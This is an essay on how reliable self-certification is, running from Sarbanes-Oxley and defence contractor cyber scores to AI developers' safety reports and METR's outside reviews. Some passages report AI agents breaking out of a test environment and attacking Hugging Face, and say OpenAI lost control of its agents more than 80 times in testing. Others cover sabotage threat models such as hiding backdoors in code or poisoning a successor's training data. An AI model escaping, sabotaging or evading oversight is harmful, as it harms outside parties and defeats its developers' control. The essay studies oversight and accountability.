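Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company that files accounts with the US securities regulator to each certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false statement or misleading omission. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, and state that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses and any fraud involving management.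 A companion section punishes wilfully false certifications with up to 20 years in prison. The hope was that this risk would make executives read the reports more carefully before signing.

Some executives did report problems. *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) identified 261 companies that disclosed at least one material weakness in their controls after the Act took effect. But all of these companies were subject to the Act, so we can't tell from the count how many would have kept quiet without it. Audits of internal controls under section 404, which the next section covers, make the count even harder to interpret.

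Two signatures can fail, as they did at the hospital company HealthSouth. In 2002, its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, and its finance chief certified accounts that contained invented earnings. All five people who had served as finance chief pleaded guilty in the fraud. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009, a civil judge, who needed less proof, ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

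The words "to my knowledge" make the certification fair to honest executives, but they also give a dishonest one a reason not to ask questions. Many executives protect themselves by having managers below them sign similar statements first. This can reveal problems, or each signer may just rely on the person below.

An AI developer could have its head of research and head of safety certify each published test result in the same way. California currently fines the company for false safety statements, so a careless signer risks less.

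### Getting a real second opinion

Blind review is the most direct way to prevent rubber-stamping. The second officer gets the transcripts and the scoring rule but not the reported score or the first officer's verdict, rescores a sample of the answers, and writes down a conclusion before the two discuss the results. This takes longer than signing a summary, perhaps a day for each release. It also keeps a junior reviewer from deferring to the first officer, because they don't yet know that officer's opinion.

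A second signature does nothing about shared incentives. If both officers own stock in the company and a delay would lower its value, two independent reviews may both favor launching on time. A signer whose pay doesn't depend on the launch would help. OpenAI's training guidelines try to change the incentive by holding leaders accountable for a run's safety case in their performance reviews, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The same guidelines would automatically pause a run if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. This is a good design because stopping the run doesn't require a junior employee to overrule a senior one.

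Vetoes can hold up sound releases, which is one reason companies limit them. If each of two officers wrongly holds up 5% of sound releases, and they err independently, together they hold up nearly 10%. Requiring a written reason for each decision makes both wrongful vetoes and wrongful approvals easier to find. The reason should name the evidence the officer examined and any doubts that remained. A stock phrase such as "reviewed, no concerns" can be pasted into any file, so an auditor who finds it in forty files has reason to doubt that the second officer examined each release.

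## How reliable has self-attestation been?

Even when two officers sign an attestation honestly, people outside the company still have only the company's word. Most AI safety claims have no other backing. Regulators have accepted self-attestation partly because it has advantages.

### Why accept a company's own word?

Self-attestation costs much less than an outside check. When the US Defense Department planned new cybersecurity rules for its suppliers, it estimated that a small contractor would spend about $37,000 to assess itself and confirm the result each year for three years, or about $105,000 if an outside firm did the assessment. Self-attestation is also faster. The invented developer can sign its refusal-test result on the day the run finishes, while an outside auditor might wait weeks for access, and customers could be using the model by then.

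The people who run a test know the most about it. The engineer who wrote the scorer knows which answers it tends to misread, and an outsider might need a month to find out. Because the work stays inside the company, it also doesn't have to show prompts about chemical weapons to another organisation.

A signed statement also creates liability, because California can seek up to $1 million from a developer that falsely states it ran a test. A developer that skipped the test and said nothing would not have lied. The penalty deters lying only if the lie is likely to be discovered and the penalty is larger than the gain. If a late release would cost the developer $10 million, a $1 million fine wouldn't be enough even if detection were certain. The developer may be more concerned about losing customers or facing private lawsuits.

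Companies sometimes disclose bad news voluntarily. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that SB 53, California's AI law, did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident. However, Hugging Face already knew about the attack, and OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret.

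### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

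The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple the lowest, with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores work out at 17%.)

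A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept its promise without publishing anything. This is quite plausible for security, where detailed disclosure could help a thief. A point doesn't prove much, because it rests on the company's own documents. Meta earned its child-protection point through partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study therefore can't measure how often companies' statements are false, but it does show that for 47% of the items, the companies had not published enough for anyone to begin checking.

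Companies that choose what to disclose tend to start with whatever helps sell the product. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but even OpenAI missed the indicator for reporting its model's limitations.

### What Anthropic reported about itself

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

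- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks in its test of model autonomy without updating the policy, which the policy arguably required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

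The missing techniques might matter, though the three days hardly do. Keeping the best of ten runs makes a model look safer in the refusal test. It has the opposite effect in a test of dangerous capabilities, where a model that gets only one attempt looks less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

Anthropic dealt with the missed deadline partly by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It argued that rushing makes evaluations worse, and it may be right. But a company that writes its own criteria can also change them so that what would have been a breach counts as compliance. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard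 to.

Larger promises have changed as well. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. By April 2026, the policy described pausing as something Anthropic could still choose to do when the policy didn't require it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also raised its threshold for help with novel weapons, from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and that its August 2026 risk report found its models did not meet the new threshold. Readers can trace these changes because Anthropic publishes its old versions and a change log, but a company's statement that it follows its policy is still worth less when the policy changes.

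In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Claude Mythos Preview. It didn't think the errors made this model significantly dangerous, but it wrote that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Few companies publish anything this unflattering. The disclosure is good evidence that Anthropic looks for its own mistakes, but it doesn't show how many the company missed.

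### What outsiders noticed

The release of Mythos Preview also led outsiders to identify a possible lapse that Anthropic had not announced. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, compares the dates with the policy then in force. That policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the added risk when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant extra risks.

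Anthropic started using the model internally on 24 February and published the discussion 42 days later, on 7 April. By then, several outside partners had been using the model for weeks. The post argues that the partners' early access probably broke the first rule and that the second is unclear, because the 30 days begin only when Anthropic "determines" that the model qualifies. One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use the model, which they couldn't. This is a fair reading, but Anthropic cited the public-deployment rule in its own report on the model when explaining why it was publishing the discussion. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from the dates alone whether Anthropic was late.

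Other developers have published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. Both companies relied on a label they had chosen, much as the invented developer did when it called a failing candidate a "preview".

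### OpenAI and California's safety law

The first public allegation that a company had breached SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. At this level, the framework calls for safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

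OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model hadn't shown this ability in the company's tests. OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its own experts. The company may have acted honestly, but it had written the rule, interpreted it in a document released with the model, and judged whether the model met that interpretation, all without needing any outsider to agree.

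The dispute returned in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that the attacking model clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. But the attack involved newer models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February. Several experts also thought the attack met the framework's definition of "critical" risk, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, OpenAI didn't answer questions about this. Johnston thought a plain reading of the framework supported the experts but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute.

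The Midas Project's next allegation, in September, was much easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in four categories, including loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without mentioning a tier in any of the three safety reports.

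OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework can't fill the gap in the newer document because it contains no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. An auditor could settle this quickly by asking for the dated assessments, but California doesn't require an audit.

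California did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, though under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and test environments, and broke its own internal policies. No court has yet ruled on these claims or on whether OpenAI breached SB 53.

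According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. Even a well-intentioned company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI also told them that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had made only 27 such incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The other incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders can't judge because, the state says, OpenAI refused to give details.

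The table shows who found each lapse or alleged lapse.

| Lapse or alleged lapse | Found by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four shortfalls in the first year of Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Anthropic disclosed them and changed the policy |
| Errors in Anthropic's processes during work on Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Anthropic disclosed them |
| Late discussion of the risks of Mythos Preview | Outsider | Readers disagree about the rule's meaning |
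| Late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Outsiders | Google published it about three weeks after release |
| No safety report for GPT-4.1 | Outsiders | OpenAI said that none was necessary |
| Missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Midas Project | OpenAI disputes the claim |
| No risk tiers for three OpenAI releases | Midas Project | OpenAI says that it complies with SB 53 |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models | Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it; California sued |

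The companies found faults in their internal processes, while outsiders mostly found missing documents and unclear wording. None of these cases involves an invented test result, but this is mildly reassuring at best, because someone who sees only published documents has almost no chance of detecting an invented result.

### When employers decide whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of software that employers use to choose among job applicants. The employer must publish a summary of the audit each year and tell applicants about the software. But the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its software does. An employer whose recruiters can overrule the software may conclude that the law does not apply.

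For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that posted nothing might have no such software, might have judged that its software didn't count, or might be ignoring its duty. They call this "null compliance".

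The audits that employers did publish looked good. Auditors compare the rate at which a tool selects each group with the rate for the most favoured group. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 0.75, and employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), even a published audit can omit some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the employer discloses the omission.

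In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

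The agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they can't complain about it. The city has a similar problem with its own AI because it relies on its agencies to report which tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

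### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

Self-attestation has a short record in AI, but the US military has used it with thousands of companies. Since 2020, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified military information have scored themselves against 110 security requirements and filed the result with the Defense Department. A perfect score is 110, and the lowest possible is −203 because some failures deduct several points.

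In January 2021, the contractor MORSECORP filed a score of 104. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its correct score was −142, but it didn't update the official figure until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. In 2025, it agreed to pay $4.6 million. The first score may have been an honest mistake, but the company left it uncorrected for almost a year after learning that it was wrong.

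In another case, the Justice Department alleged that the Georgia Institute of Technology had filed a score of 98 for a fictitious computing environment, not for any system that held the military's information. The university's research arm settled the case for $875,000 in 2025. The alleged conduct is comparable to testing one AI model and releasing another, and nobody could have detected it from the score alone.

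Both cases reached prosecutors through whistleblowers, so we can't tell from them how common false scores are. In 2019, before the scoring system began, the Defense Department's inspector general audited a small group of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the security measures in their contracts. The sample was not random, but the problem clearly extended beyond one or two dishonest companies.

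The cases do support the argument about liability. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and receive part of the money it recovers. An employee who knows that a score is false therefore has a financial reason to report it, even if the employer will never admit it. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies but doesn't pay them.

The Defense Department has since decided that self-assessment is not enough for most contractors that hold this kind of information. A rule that took effect in November 2025 phases in certification by outside assessors. Most contractors could still assess themselves in the first year, but relevant new contracts are scheduled to require outside certification from 10 November 2026. It is too early to know how much this will improve security, or how many contractors will leave the market because of the cost.

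### Small companies without an auditor's opinion

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows a better comparison because only some companies need an auditor's opinion on their financial controls. Section 404(a) requires the managers of a listed company to assess these controls. Section 404(b) also requires an auditor's attestation, but exempts smaller companies.

In the late 2010s, roughly 40% of the smallest listed companies, which are exempt from auditor attestation, reported that their controls were ineffective, compared with fewer than 10% of companies that needed it. Small companies often have too few staff to separate duties properly, so their controls are probably weaker. Still, the figures show that many managers will sign an unfavourable statement when the law requires them to report and the problem is hard to deny.

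Managers also miss weaknesses in their own controls. *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (Bedard and Graham, 2011) used audit firms' records of companies where both managers and auditors had tested the controls. Auditors had found about three-quarters of the weaknesses that remained unfixed at the end of the year, and managers tended to rate weaknesses as less serious than the auditors did. The three-quarters figure may overstate what managers miss, because they had already fixed some of what they found and may have searched less thoroughly knowing that auditors were coming. Even so, an AI developer's safety team is unlikely to find every problem in its own tests.

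In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated the exemption's financial effects between 2007 and 2014. Exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees, but some of them probably had weak controls that they did not disclose. The researchers estimated that failing to fix these weaknesses reduced earnings by $719 million. They also estimated that share prices were slow to reflect the weaknesses, which delayed a $935 million fall in total market value. That delay mostly transferred money from people who bought the shares too early to people who sold them, so the fairer comparison is $719 million against $388 million. This suggests that the exemption cost more than it saved, but the result depends on a statistical guess about which companies had hidden weaknesses.

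Kinney and Shepardson (2011) took a more favourable view in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?* They compared small companies that began to publish managers' reports with companies that also began to have their controls audited. They concluded that, for small companies, a manager's report with an ordinary audit of the accounts may be a cost-effective alternative to an audit of controls.

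An exempt company still has an outside auditor who checks its accounts every year and may find errors that show a control has failed. The hypothetical AI developer has no equivalent outside check. Even if self-attestation works tolerably well for small companies' controls, it may be much less reliable for safety tests that no outsider sees.

### Which failures would better records catch?

These cases contain five kinds of failure, and the remedies differ.

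| Kind of failure | Example | Would better records catch it? | What an outsider adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | MORSECORP leaves its score at 104 after learning it is −142 | Yes, if the signer can't alter them | Someone with the power to open the records |
| Vague promise | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy | No | A ruling on the meaning before the release |
| Selective reporting | California's count of over 80 incidents, with 27 public | Yes, if the list of incidents is complete | A comparison of the full list with the published one |
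| Honest error | Anthropic's evaluations lack basic techniques | Often | Expertise the company lacks, and a fresh look |
| Deciding that a duty doesn't apply | Employers under Local Law 144 | Rarely, because an excluded case may leave no record | A decision on scope by someone else |

Companies can fix many honest errors without outside help. A calendar reminder would have caught Anthropic's three-day delay, and a checklist would have caught the missing techniques. Outsiders are needed for errors that nobody in the company recognises as errors, or that its systems never detect. OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack on Hugging Face, so even a tamper-proof log of its alerts would not have shown the attack.

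Signed logs and complete lists of runs help most against false statements and selective reporting. But someone has to read these records to discover a lie, and the company controls who can. An internal auditor could find that a developer published 27 of 80 incidents, but may not be free to tell the public. Outside auditors would have more freedom, though they also miss things and have their own reasons to be lenient.

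Vague promises should be clarified before a model is released. After release, the company has a strong reason to prefer whichever reading makes it compliant, and its critics may prefer the opposite one. A developer could reduce the problem with little effort by adding examples to its framework, such as one showing whether giving a model to 40 partner organisations counts as public deployment. An independent body could also rule on unclear terms before anyone knows which reading will suit the company.

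Decisions about scope are the hardest to check, because a company that declares itself exempt may produce no tests, reports or files to audit. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by basing scope on facts outsiders can verify, as SB 53 does in part with its revenue threshold. They can also require companies that claim an exemption to file a statement. For example, New York City could require every employer to file one line saying whether it uses software to screen applicants and why any such software falls outside the law. An employer that filed nothing would then be in breach, and one that wrongly answered "no" would have made a false statement, which investigators could check against its software contracts.

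## What have outside reviewers inside AI companies found?

An outsider with access to a company's files could settle many of these disputes quickly. METR, the nonprofit that compared the twelve safety frameworks, has had some such access at Anthropic since October 2025. It began by reading one of Anthropic's risk reports and asking questions about it. By August 2026, its staff were working inside the company. METR's published reviews mostly assess whether Anthropic's arguments about risk are sound, which is different from checking test logs against published scores. METR has also compared a public statement by Anthropic with the private version, and the two gave readers different impressions.

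### Reviewing a finished argument

In 2025, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding backdoors in code or poisoning its successors' training data. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low.

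For this review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind its ruling that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. METR also interviewed key employees and, in an "assurance checklist", asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions that METR's conclusion depended on. It followed up on some of the answers, asking, for example, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

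METR published the checklist but not Anthropic's responses. A "yes" on such a list is still a self-attestation, though a better one than a general public promise, because the question is specific and the reviewer can ask for more. METR worked from documents and answers that Anthropic supplied, so it would probably have missed a careful lie.

The report improved during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final one lists 9 and 3. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were no longer listed. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. The public report then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure of training that accounts for better methods as well as more computing. The estimate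 itself was not made public, which METR thought was appropriate.

METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the public report and that, of the redacted material, only the estimate and some details about the two Opus models mattered to its assessment. Readers can't see the redacted text, so it helps that an outsider has read it and judged whether it affects the conclusion.

However, someone who reads only the final review can't see most of the problems that Anthropic fixed. METR (2026) dealt with this by publishing two reviews of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of a revised version it received on 3 March. Readers can compare the two to see what changed after an outsider objected.

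The most critical review came in May, when METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued in the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how employees used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and questions framed in a way that made the results hard to trust. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response to one question as a negative response. This misreporting probably had a small effect, but nobody could have discovered it from the public summary.

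METR agreed with the conclusion anyway because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating it completely. Six months later, METR reported that such a speedup was probably happening.

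The February report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic did not publish. METR (2026) had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### Four companies at once

A review of one company's report covers only the risks the company chose to write about. In November 2025, METR (2025) announced a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry. The first was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered the AI agents these companies used internally from 16 February to 16 March, and focused on whether an agent might cause harm on purpose.

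METR requested information from each company and tested internal models. It could read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR then wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report but had no editorial control over the report itself.

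A company could still influence such a report by approving the release of only the evidence that helps it. To guard against this, METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, no further redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions. This assurance is valuable, but it covers only what the companies gave METR, not any serious incident a company might have left out of its answers.

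METR can catch some omissions by asking several companies similar questions and comparing their answers, which a reviewer who sees only one company cannot do. If three companies report dozens of minor incidents with their agents and a fourth reports none, METR can ask the fourth whether its agents really cause so few incidents or its records are poor.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reports. It also disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had been off for 133 million conversations with contractors. The filters were off for these conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed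 models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's 186-page report, Mowshowitz (2026) was grateful for the new information and came away with a moderately better opinion of the company, provided that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Ordinary readers couldn't check whether it was, but METR could for part of the report because it had the private version.

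The most important difference concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described this as Anthropic's belief that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

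The public statement was true, since Anthropic's best guess was below two. But a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, when the estimate was 1.97, only 1.5% below two. The factor of two also mattered because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. If the invented developer's model had refused 950 out of 1,000 prompts and the developer had announced only that it "passed", readers would likewise not have known how close the result was to the threshold.

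METR reviewed another section of the report, on misaligned models, under much weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of their review or veto its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed only some wording and methodology in response to its comments. But if Anthropic had vetoed publication, the public might never have known that the review existed.

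### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's deepest investigation began two days before the risk report came out. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. That is roughly 140 working days of staff time, half of what Gomez and colleagues' sample internal audit plan allows for three audits of a single risk.

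METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Brinsa describes this as the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

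The calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the index's growth rate since October 2025 with its earlier rate.

| Calculation | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
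| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last figure casts some doubt on the main conclusion. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration may not be real.

Inside access let reviewers include Anthropic's unreleased models, which raised the main estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the released models could have concluded that there was a single jump with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

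But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. AP (2026) left out the limit to well-specified tasks when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

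### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The first is that the company's overall progress in capabilities is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the speed-up could plausibly be due to AI automating the research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

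Three opinions on whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold appeared within a week in early November. Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thought that Anthropic had crossed it.

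Some of the disagreement comes from comparing two different quantities. In August, Anthropic estimated how much faster its research went than it would have without AI. Cotra describes the threshold as a comparison of today's progress with past progress. The two numbers differ if anything besides AI has sped up the work.

METR's figures allow an estimate of this difference. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress has doubled from a speed of 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the speed without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be making the research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which is below Anthropic's factor of two. Overall progress would still have doubled, which meets the first condition of the threshold. Anthropic's statement in August and Cotra's conclusion in November could therefore both be right.

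The 80% is disputed too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is less than half. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power. His argument uses a model in which

progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

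If combined human and AI labour doubles while compute stays the same, progress becomes only about 1.46 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If compute also doubles, doubling labour is enough, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Any new staff would further reduce AI's share of the gain.

According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli's argument is about compute used to run experiments, so the two claims may not conflict directly. It is also unclear how to count compute that Anthropic bought because AI had made its researchers more productive. One could credit AI with the whole gain, or only with the part that came from labour. The policy requires only that the gain be "plausibly attributable" to AI, which allows either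 answer.

Even with perfect agreement on the definitions, METR's estimate was too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of two. The central figure of 1.9 is below the threshold, but the confidence interval extends from well below two to well above it. Anthropic could have avoided part of this problem by deciding in advance which index and baseline to use, and whether the central estimate or the upper end of the interval counts. The policy lets Anthropic decide whether it has crossed the threshold, so METR can publish a different view but can't make that decision.

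### The missing evidence

METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors. This concern is sensible, since other laboratories would be interested in a detailed account of how one of them doubled its pace, but it could justify withholding almost anything useful about the subject.

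METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

The missing evidence matters most for the forecast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, which is probably its most alarming conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Outsiders can dispute the benchmark trend, as Tadepalli and others have, but they cannot check this analysis and can only decide whether to trust METR. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Another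 careful reviewer might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

In the October 2025 review, Anthropic's redactions were small, and METR found that only a few mattered. A year later, METR had seen far more evidence but could show readers a smaller share of what had convinced it. Evidence that is more useful to a reviewer also tends to be more useful to a competitor, so deeper access may often lead to more redaction.

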